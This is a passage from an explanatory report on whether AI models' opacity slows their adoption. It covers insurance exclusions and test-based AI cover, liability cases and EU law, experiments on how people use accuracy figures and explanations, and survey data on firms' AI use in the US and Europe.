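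Nobody seems to know how many policies now exclude AI. Verisk's head of liability, who helped write the exclusion forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Trout and colleagues estimated that, as of March, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude AI. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) still described a market with no clear standard.

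Insurers are acting mostly on losses they anticipate. In October, John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The number of lawsuits has grown quickly, but many concern copyright, privacy or what companies told their shareholders. An insurer could have good reason to exclude those claims even if it fully understood the model.

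### Specialist cover based on tests

Other insurers have started to sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered aiSure since 2018. According to CSIS, the insurer and the customer agree on a target for a measure such as accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays if the model misses it. Neither side has to establish why the model got worse. Munich Re has also evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures its performance.

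Armilla sells policies that cover poor performance, invented facts and some regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer. The Lloyd's of London underwriters Chaucer and Axis Capital back these policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the report by Trout and colleagues, certifies AI agents and insures them for up to $50 million.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test results to set prices while claims data are scarce. They recommend realistic performance tests, attempts by hired experts to make the system misbehave, and audits of the customer's safeguards. Insurers would repeat the tests as models changed. Their report cites an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The models were about equally capable, but some produced far more of the text than others, apparently because their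 safeguards differed. An insurer could use such a result to charge one customer more than another without examining the internal workings of either model.

Tests of this kind are better at measuring common failures than at ruling out a rare fault that many customers share. Insurers can limit that risk by capping what they pay, as the bank limited its losses by capping the size of payments, but large customers then bear most of a very large loss themselves.

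Some specialist policies also exclude the customers who know least about the models they use. CSIS notes that an AI extension from the insurer AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those using outside services such as ChatGPT. An insurer can check the training data and testing of a model its customer controls, but a customer using ChatGPT can provide little of this information.

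It is hard to tell how much protection these products offer. Leung and colleagues relied mainly on insurers' public descriptions and warn that the contracts may cover less. AIUC also profits if firms decide that ordinary policies are inadequate, a conflict of interest that critics raise in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

### Who pays when nobody can explain the error

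The contract between an AI developer and a business customer usually determines who bears the loss from an AI error. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and that other developers offer comparable terms. Under such terms, a firm that pays $50,000 a year and suffers a $2 million loss could recover at most $50,000. Developers offer to cover some copyright claims against their customers, but not claims such as injury, discrimination or defamation.

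People outside the contract often have to prove negligence, which means showing that a firm failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. An opaque model can make both hard to prove. The firm may blame the developer's model, the developer may blame how the firm set it up, and the injured person may have no evidence against either.

Sometimes a claimant doesn't need to know how the AI system works. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly indicated that passengers could claim the reduced fare after travelling. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about CAD 812, including interest and fees. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions,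 but the tribunal ruled that a company is responsible for all the information on its website.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the kind of software it used, and Moffatt didn't have to explain why the chatbot made the mistake. The tribunal found the airline liable because the answer was false, Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The decision does not bind other courts, and the case was unusually simple because anyone could compare the answer with the airline's written policy. A patient whose tumour an AI system missed would have a harder case, because careful doctors also miss tumours and the error alone would not show a lack of reasonable care.

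### European rules on the burden of proof

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with this difficulty. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Claimants don't have to prove that the maker was careless, but they normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage.

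A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses, if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Another presumption applies when, even after disclosure, technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the damage. The claimant then only has to show that the disputed point is likely. The directive's preamble adds that someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain the system's particular characteristics to show this difficulty. The maker can rebut the presumption, but it has to find the evidence to do so. A company that can't explain its model therefore has a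 reason to keep thorough test records.

Makers can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence may suit opaque models, although member states may restrict it. It depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a company could not use its own inadequate testing as an excuse. Courts may have to decide whether the defence covers a fault that only better interpretability would have revealed.

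The directive covers only individuals, for death, injury, property damage and data loss, and it excludes property and data used solely for professional purposes. It would not help an applicant unfairly refused a loan or a bank that lost $2 million to a misdirected payment. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor quoted by CSIS, thinks the reform keeps the main limitations that made the original 1985 directive ineffective.

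The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. In some cases, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so fault-based claims still depend on the law of each member state.

### Whether missing cover has slowed deployment

CSIS predicts that adoption in the United States will "undoubtedly slow" if insurers widely exclude AI from coverage, because many firms treat an activity they can't insure as prohibited. That is plausible where a client demands proof of insurance before signing a contract. But CSIS doesn't identify any firm that abandoned an AI project because it couldn't get insurance, or estimate how many have.

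Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. Those leaders might have slowed down even with full insurance. In another survey they cite, more than 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. The second survey shows demand for insurance, but it doesn't show that firms will avoid AI without it.

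AIUC estimates that about $200 billion of US economic output in ten years' time depends on whether insurers support AI adoption. It took an International Monetary Fund forecast of the gains from AI and changed the US "preparedness" score from 0.77 to 0.71 in one case and 0.79 in the other. The $200 billion is the difference in output between the two cases. AIUC chose these scores without data on how insurance affects adoption, so the figure is little more than an illustration.

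Building contractors provide weak evidence that insurance exclusions have not had a large effect so far. Nearly all the filings that Trades Coverage counted concern types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly carry. In a 2026 industry survey, 38% of contractors said AI had measurably affected their business, up from 17% the year before. But many of them may not have had an exclusion in their policies yet, or may not have noticed it.

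The silent policies may even have encouraged firms to use AI, because the firms paid no extra premium for the risk. When an insurer adds an AI exclusion, the firm has to bear the cost of errors itself or reduce the risk. A large company can set money aside or create its own insurance subsidiary. A small one may carry on without cover, and someone it harms could then win in court and still not be paid in full.

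Researchers could measure how AI exclusions affect adoption, because policies renew at different times and some state regulators have approved more exclusions than others. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests. If exclusions slow deployment, firms whose renewed policies contain one should cut back on AI, or give it less autonomy, compared with similar firms still waiting to renew.

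## How users respond to accuracy figures and explanations

People may avoid an AI model because they don't know how good it is, or because they don't know how it works. Test results can solve the first problem, and only the second calls for interpretability or explanations. Many experiments on trust in AI change only what people know about a model's quality, so they tell us less about the effects of not knowing how a model works than their results might suggest.

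### A market for lemons

George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can shrink when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half the used cars in a town are good and half are lemons, bad cars that look fine. Buyers would pay $10,000 for a good car and $4,000 for a lemon, while owners would accept $8,000 and $3,000. Buyers who can't tell the cars apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars refuse that price, so the good cars go unsold even though buyers value them at $2,000 more than their owners do. Once buyers realise that only lemons are for sale, they offer no more than $4,000.

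AI buyers, like car buyers, could struggle to judge quality before they buy. A developer that spends heavily on reliability can't charge more for its model if customers can't distinguish it from a cheaper one that makes more mistakes. The problem may also last longer with AI, because a buyer usually discovers a bad car within months, but a model's rare failures may not appear for years.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested how people choose in a market like this. They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions: ten on whether a photograph of skin showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about 10 pence, for a right answer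 and nothing for a wrong one. After each decision, they learned whether the answer was right and got ten new systems to choose from.

Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. All the lemons had poor training data, but a third of them had a high accuracy score, like a model that does well on a public benchmark and badly on real cases. The researchers varied the number of lemons among the ten systems (three, six or nine) and whether participants saw the accuracy scores, which produced six groups of 50 people. A seventh group of 30 people faced nine lemons and saw both the accuracy score and a rating of the training data, which together identified the one good system with certainty.

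Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to get about 55% of answers right by themselves. Delegating therefore makes sense only if the chosen system is likely to do better than that. With these settings, the chance of a right answer from a delegated decision is:

| Lemons among ten systems | Choosing any system at random | Choosing at random among high accuracy scores |
|---|---|---|
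| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

The accuracy scores helped participants choose better systems but didn't lead them to delegate more often. With three lemons, people who saw the scores earned 36 coins more per ten decisions than people who didn't, or about 1.2 more right answers. The gain was 24 coins with six lemons and 8 coins with nine, though the gain with nine could have been due to chance. With the scores, people did almost as well with six lemons as with three.

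Participants delegated about 60% of decisions to AI when three of the systems on sale were bad ("lemons"), 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. These figures combine people who had accuracy scores with people who didn't. A typical participant should have delegated every decision when there were three lemons and none when there were nine. People overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of feedback hardly corrected them. Hidden quality can therefore lead people to use AI too much or too little, depending on how many bad systems are on sale.

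Participants who were fully informed about the systems' quality earned 91 more coins per ten decisions, or about three extra right answers, than those who faced nine lemons (low-quality systems) with no information. But the fully informed group delegated only 57.7% of its decisions, although it could always pick a system that was right 90% of the time. By making the other decisions themselves, these participants lost an average of 147 coins, or about five right answers out of 30.

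Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. The experiment can't distinguish between these reasons, though participants' stated willingness to take risks did not explain how much they delegated. The group was small, so the 57.7% figure is rough.

Even this group knew nothing about how the systems reached their answers, so someone who agrees with Amodei could reply that participants held back for that reason.

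### Showing people how a model works

Psychologists noticed people's reluctance to use good models well before chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well students would do in a business degree. People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even though the model did better than human forecasters. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a model's. In a 2018 paper, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

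This reluctance is not universal. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Opacity could explain part of the aversion Dietvorst found, because the participants knew nothing about the model's reasoning.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested that possibility online with 280 people. Participants predicted how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day, and could earn up to £5 for accuracy. All learned that a model's predictions were off by 80 bicycles on average. About half also saw charts of how much each of the six factors added to or subtracted from the prediction. The model only added these amounts together, so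 the charts showed how it actually worked.

The researchers also varied how much control people had over the model's predictions. One group had to use them unchanged or not at all, another could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles, and a third could change them freely, so it didn't have to choose whether to use the model.

| Group | Share choosing to use the model |
|---|---|
| Did not see the charts | 60.2% |
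| Saw the charts | 63.9% |
| Could not adjust predictions | 51.1% |
| Could adjust by up to 50 | 73.9% |

Control made a large difference, while the charts made a small difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 180 people faced this choice, so the data are consistent with any effect from a drop in use of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 18. A moderate benefit is still possible. Participants also saw the charts only once, before they started, and may not have studied them.

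*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports similar results from earlier experiments with about 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. They all got the same predictions, but only some could see the model's whole calculation. Those who saw it were not significantly more likely to follow the predictions. They were also worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at.

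The models in both studies were simple enough for an ordinary person to follow. Nobody can yet make a large language model that easy to understand, so the results don't show how people would react if they understood one. But if opacity alone put many people off, removing it completely should have had a clearer effect, even in these easy tasks. Designers who want people to use a model would probably do better to let them correct it than to make it easier to understand.

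### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, but the explanation may not match the calculation behind the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of explanations on 308 people in the United States.

Participants answered yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. For each question, participants saw a response from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, so they could add or remove an explanation or links to sources without changing the answer.

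| What participants saw | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| All three | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the study used questions where the wrong answer often sounded more plausible than the right one.

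Whether explanations help overall depends on how reliable the model is. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, explanations would have led them to accept about 10 more right answers and about 0.5 more wrong ones per hundred questions. That would be worthwhile for trivia, but not for work where accepting a wrong answer does more than about 21 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good.

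Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers exposed the error by contradicting themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. They evidently read the explanations and used them to judge the answers. However, the researchers collected the responses in mid-2024, and a newer model may give more consistent explanations for wrong answers, which would make the explanations less useful as a warning.

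A supplier could therefore increase customers' reliance on its model by adding fluent explanations, without improving the model or anyone's understanding of it. Higher trust after an explanation is poor evidence that the explanation worked. A better test is whether people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, an effect Kim and colleagues found for sources alone.

### Paying for explanations and avoiding them

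Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that people sometimes avoid explanations of AI predictions, although users put off by opacity should be willing to pay for them, or at least accept free ones. Participants acted as loan officers who could consult an AI model's predictions of which borrowers would default. Their decisions determined whether a private lender actually made one or both of two $10,000 loans, according to the experiment's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025).

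When explanations revealed that the model had given borrowers lower ratings for being non-White or female, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. This looks like wilful ignorance, because someone who hasn't read the explanation can follow a profitable recommendation without feeling responsible for discrimination. Participants avoided the explanations less when Chan described them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details.

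The model was easier for these participants to use because it was opaque. A firm might also prefer an opaque model, particularly if an explanation would create a record of a problem it would then have to fix. Laws that require lenders to give reasons limit that choice.

In a second experiment, Chan found that people undervalued explanations, even when an explanation would have made their decisions more accurate. To value an explanation properly, people have to imagine what it might reveal and how they would act in each case, and the participants failed to do this. A buyer's refusal to pay extra for an explainable model is therefore weak evidence that the explanation would not help the buyer.

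### Radiologists who underused good predictions

Experts who accept that an AI model is accurate can still fail to benefit from it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with an AI model's estimate of the probability of each disease, with the patient's clinical history (including symptoms and laboratory results), or with both. The researchers compared the radiologists' assessments with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the diseases have no definitive test.

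Participants read about the model's past performance and studied 50 examples of its output before they began. The model was more accurate than 78% of them, so most would have done better by copying it. When they saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the model's but did not become more accurate on average. Giving them the clinical history, which the model did not have, reduced their errors by about 4%.

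Gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average. The predictions helped when they rated a disease as very unlikely and did harm when they were uncertain. About 48% of radiologists improved with AI. Disbelief in the predictions seems to explain little of the failure to improve on average, since only 16% of the radiologists who completed a survey afterwards thought the model was inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

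To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence correctly. They used the odds of disease, meaning the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

Here, the strength of the evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. A person who weighs everything correctly has b = d = 1. The estimates for the radiologists were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the model's evidence only about a quarter of the correct weight. For example, a radiologist who thinks there is a 20% chance that a disease is present has odds of 1 to 4. If independent evidence from the model should multiply those odds by 16, the probability should rise to 80%. With the estimated weights, it rises only to 38%.

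The model's predictions sometimes did harm because the radiologists treated them as independent of their own judgement, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. That mistake alone would have moved their judgement in the right direction, but not far enough.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray that would normally lead the model to put the chance of disease at 60%. If the model puts it at only 30%, that suggests the shadow is less worrying than it looks, and the radiologist should become less confident that the disease is present. Someone who ignores the overlap between their own evidence and the model's becomes more confident instead, because 30% is above 10%. In 22.5% of the assessments, ignoring the overlap reversed the direction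 in which the model's evidence pointed.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, either the model or a radiologist should decide most cases alone. Even if missing a disease is extremely harmful, radiologists should take part in only about half the cases, usually without seeing the model's prediction. Firms that keep a person in charge because the model is opaque may therefore gain little unless they also teach that person how to use its output.

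*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people change their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect, the tendency to give AI recommendations too little weight. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the radiologists' data and found that those who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more from the model. Users may therefore need to understand both the AI and their own accuracy.

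Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists probabilities without reasons, so they did not test whether interpretability would help. An explanation might correct the second mistake, for example by showing radiologists that the model had relied on the same shadow they had. But it could also make the prediction more persuasive without revealing that overlap. The researchers caution that their results may not apply to generative AI, and the model they used dates from 2019.

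In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found a similar problem across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

### From paid tasks to workplaces

Little of this carries over directly to a firm deciding whether to buy an AI model. In the lemons experiment, a mistake cost the participant 10 pence. A firm may worry about a rare loss of millions. None of these experiments reproduced that risk, so they leave Amodei's argument about high-stakes finance largely untested. A firm can also run a trial, negotiate a contract or limit what the model may do, while participants had to decide alone within minutes. Participants also did not have to justify their choice to a regulator.

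The experiments are more relevant to employees who can choose whether to follow a model their firm has already bought. Even for these employees, a single session may be misleading, because people change how they use a tool as they get used to it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots at first, but only 12% by the second year.

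The radiologists may have agreed with the software more often because they learned from experience that it was usually right. They may also have become less careful, or the software may have improved, so the increase in agreement doesn't prove that diagnoses became more accurate. Patients' death rate did not change, which is mildly reassuring. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the software flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. They all used the same software, so its opacity alone can't explain why some trusted it much more than others.

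## How many firms use AI and why others do not

About a fifth of US firms used AI in the first half of 2026. Most firms with no plans to use it think it doesn't apply to their business, and far fewer mention privacy, cost or a lack of skilled staff. Government surveys rarely list the fact that nobody can explain how the models work as a possible reason for holding back. National statistics therefore can't measure how much this reduces adoption, but they give some idea of how large the effect could be.

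### What counts as using AI

The most frequently updated figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that 17–20% said yes between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026. TechInformed (2026) cites a government working paper that puts the share slightly higher, at just over 21% for the second quarter. Census data up to August 9, collected on *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, show that roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest use AI.

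Adoption varies widely between sectors. In early May, 39.7% of information firms and 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers. The national average was 19.8%, so opacity has not kept AI out of finance altogether. But a bank counts as a user whether it drafts marketing emails with AI or lets a model release payments, so Amodei could still be right about the riskiest uses.

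*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, based on detailed Census questions from the winter of 2025–26. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Employees who used generative AI mostly used it for writing or editing, and about half of firms reported using it to look up information. Two-thirds of firms used AI only to help people with their tasks, without replacing any tasks or creating new ones. An employee usually sees this kind of output before anyone acts on it, so checking it takes little effort and not understanding how the model works does little harm.

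Employees used AI for work in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function, so some employees use AI even though their firm has not formally adopted it. A manager who rejects AI because it is opaque may not be able to stop employees from using it.

### Why US estimates run from 18% to 78%

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares the Census results with two other surveys from November 2025. The respondents are individuals in the Real-Time Population Survey and senior executives in the Survey of Business Uncertainty. The table also includes the employment-weighted rate that Bonney and colleagues calculated from the Census data.

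| Survey | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
| Census, employment-weighted | The same, with each firm counted in proportion to its workers | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, employment-weighted | Firms whose executives report using AI | 78% |

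The measured rate of AI adoption depends on whether firms are weighted by their number of workers, because most firms are tiny. Suppose nine firms have 10 workers each, a tenth firm has 910, and only the large one uses AI. The adoption rate is 10% if every firm counts equally, but 91% if each counts in proportion to its workers. In the United States, the firms most likely to use AI are those with at least 250 workers, which make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers.

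Allen thinks the biggest reason the figures differ is probably that the surveys sample different groups and count different things. That explains well why a survey of workers gives a higher figure than a survey of firms. But weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure only from 18% to 32%, less than a quarter of the way to the executives' 78%, so most of that gap must have other causes.

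The reported rate of AI use depends partly on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". A factory that used AI only for emails could truthfully answer no. The Bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the reported rate rose by 7.5 percentage points in manufacturing, to about 2.6 times its previous level, and by 10.6 points in professional services. Under the old wording, the national rate had reached just under 10% in September. A chart that joined the two series would show adoption almost doubling in three months, mostly because of the new question. Allen suggests that firms may still take the question to mean fairly substantial use.

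Survey estimates of AI use also depend on who responds. About 10% of Census respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI. Executives should know more about their firms, but Allen notes that they may feel pressure to report using AI because it makes them look efficient.

Bonney and colleagues report that around 10% of the firms in the Census Bureau's sample, or 117,000 of about 1.2 million, responded while the survey included detailed AI questions. With that many answers, chance errors are tiny, but the reported rate of AI use can still be wrong if AI users are more or less willing to respond than other firms. If they were one and a half times as likely to respond, for example, a reported rate of 18% would mean a true rate of about 13%. The Bureau weights the answers to represent US firms, but it can't fully correct for this difference without knowing which of the firms that didn't respond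 use AI.

### Wide but shallow use in Europe

In 2025, 19.95% of European Union firms with at least ten workers used AI, according to data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, cited in the AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. The council advises the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. The rate was 17% for firms with 10–49 workers and 55% for those with 250 or more. Eurostat counts a firm as a user if it uses at least one of eight listed technologies. The 2024 list had seven, so part of the increase since then comes from the longer list.

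The European Central Bank (ECB) found a much higher rate in the same year. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* reports that around 70% of about 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries used AI to some extent, but only 7% described their use as significant. The 70% could include firms where one person occasionally uses a chatbot.

British figures follow the same pattern. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) that about 35% of firms with at least ten workers used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. Only 10% of the firms using AI said they used it extensively, or about 3.5% of all firms of that size. Firms using AI used an average of 1.6 of the technologies on the ONS's list, up from 1.4 in 2023. The ONS survey's response rate was 26.7%, higher than the US survey's but still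 low enough that differences between firms that responded and those that did not could affect the results.

An earlier British survey found less use but covered how firms control AI in more detail. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is based on 3,500 telephone interviews from February to May 2025 with firms that had at least five workers. Of these firms, 16% used AI. Among those users, 67% applied significant human input or checking to its outputs, 17% applied some, and 2% applied none. In longer interviews, several firms said that the employee who had used the AI was responsible for checking the result, and few had a set procedure.

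The bank example would lead us to expect this combination of widespread use and frequent checking when a model's failure rate is uncertain, because a firm can adopt the model and still refuse to let it work alone. The combination does not prove that opacity causes the checking. A firm might also read every AI-written blog post because the model often makes mistakes, or because it would check a new employee's writing too.

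### Reasons that firms give

The Census Bureau asks firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months why not, and they can give more than one reason. Maggie Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports that about 63% of these firms in North Carolina said AI was not applicable to their business. About 22% each cited a lack of knowledge about AI and concerns about privacy or security, while about 7% cited cost and 6% a lack of skilled workers. North Carolina is close to the national average on the main measures of adoption, so its firms' answers are probably a fair guide to the rest of the country.

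In Eurostat's 2025 data, 70% of the firms asked cited a lack of expertise as a reason for not using AI, 54% cited unclear legal consequences and 53% cited concerns about data protection and privacy. Only 18% said AI was not useful to them.

Eurostat and the Census Bureau ask different firms why they don't use AI. Eurostat records reasons only for firms that have considered AI but don't use it, 11.1% of those it covers. The Census Bureau asks every firm with no plans to use AI, 56.4% of the total in North Carolina according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Multiplying the percentage that gave each reason by the share of firms asked makes the results comparable, as percentages of all firms covered.

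| Reason | Share of firms asked | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|
| **North Carolina** | | |
| Not applicable | 63% | 36% |
| Lack of knowledge | 22% | 12% |
| Privacy or security | 22% | 12% |
| Cost | 7% | 4% |
| **European Union** | | |
| Lack of expertise | 70% | 7.8% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 54% | 5.9% |
| Data protection and privacy | 53% | 5.8% |
| Not useful | 18% | 2.0% |

Each reason EU firms give for not using AI now applies to fewer than 8% of firms. Sixty-nine percent of EU firms neither use AI nor have ever considered using it, and Eurostat has no data on their reasons. Many would probably say, as the firms in North Carolina did, that AI has nothing to do with their business.

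Only about 2% of medium-sized and large EU firms call AI not useful, according to Markeviciute's *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*. Firms that had never considered AI had no chance to give this answer, so the low figure does not establish Markeviciute's conclusion that most firms understand AI might be useful.

In Markeviciute's figures, large firms that don't use AI cite privacy and unclear legal consequences more often than non-users in general. Among all EU firms with at least 250 workers, 9.3% cited privacy as a reason for not using AI and 8.1% cited unclear legal consequences. Since 55% of large firms already use AI, these are about 21% and 18% of those that don't. Among EU firms of all sizes that don't use AI, only about 7% cited each reason. Large firms are more likely to have considered AI seriously, and they may also have lawyers who have identified risks. If opacity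 does deter firms, its effect is likely to be greater among large firms than in the national totals.

### How the question changes the answer

Two British surveys show how little the size of a reported barrier can mean by itself. DSIT asked all firms, including current users, what prevented or had previously prevented them from adopting AI. The most common answers were:

| Barrier | Share of firms |
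|---|---|
| No identified use for AI | 71% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% |
| No tools or platforms for developing models | 48% |
| Too complex to integrate | 29% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% |
| Cost | 23% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% |

No more than about 5% of the firms DSIT asked reported no barriers. When the ONS asked a similar question in June 2026, 41% of firms with at least ten workers reported none. At most about 18% of firms in any size group cited a lack of expertise. The ONS asked what had prevented or delayed adoption in the last three months, while DSIT asked about any time in the past. Firms may also have learned more about AI in the year between the surveys, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

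DSIT's summary calls ethical concerns the most significant barrier because 80% of the firms that cited them rated them as significant, the highest share for any barrier. But only 22% of firms cited ethical concerns, so about 18% of all firms considered them a significant barrier. The same calculation gives about 20% for unclear regulation, 36% for limited skills and 44% for the lack of an identified use.

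The answers to DSIT's question also add up to more than 300%, so the average firm named about three barriers. Removing one would often leave two. A shop that finds the regulation unclear but also has no idea what it would use AI for will not buy a model just because a court clarifies the law. To find out what would change a firm's decision, researchers would have to ask which barrier would still stop it if the others were gone.

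Unclear regulation seems to matter more to firms that are close to adopting AI. In DSIT's survey, 43% of firms planning to use AI cited it, compared with 28% of all firms. Only 219 firms were planning to use AI, but it makes sense that a firm would look into the rules once it had a use in mind. Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade covered these topics again in *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), using 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April 2026, followed by 50 longer ones. Repeating the survey makes it easier to tell lasting barriers from those that fade as firms get used to AI.

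The ECB ran an experiment to test whether firms' beliefs about their competitors affect their investment in AI. Around 80% of firms underestimated how many similar firms used AI, by an average of about 18 percentage points. When researchers told a randomly chosen group about competitors' past AI investments, those firms raised their own planned investment by nearly 2 percentage points, even though the researchers had not made any model easier to understand. Some firms hold back because they think their competitors do too, but probably few would name this as a barrier in a survey.

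### Whether firms could blame opacity

None of the European questionnaires lists opacity as a reason for not using AI. Eurostat's options cover cost, expertise, compatibility with existing systems, data, privacy, legal consequences, ethics and usefulness. DSIT's are similar but include others, such as dependence on a single supplier. The ONS options in March 2025 were cost, finding a use, employees' concerns, expertise, availability, security and uncertainty about regulation. Firms in the two British surveys could also choose "other", but only 5% of firms in DSIT's survey did.

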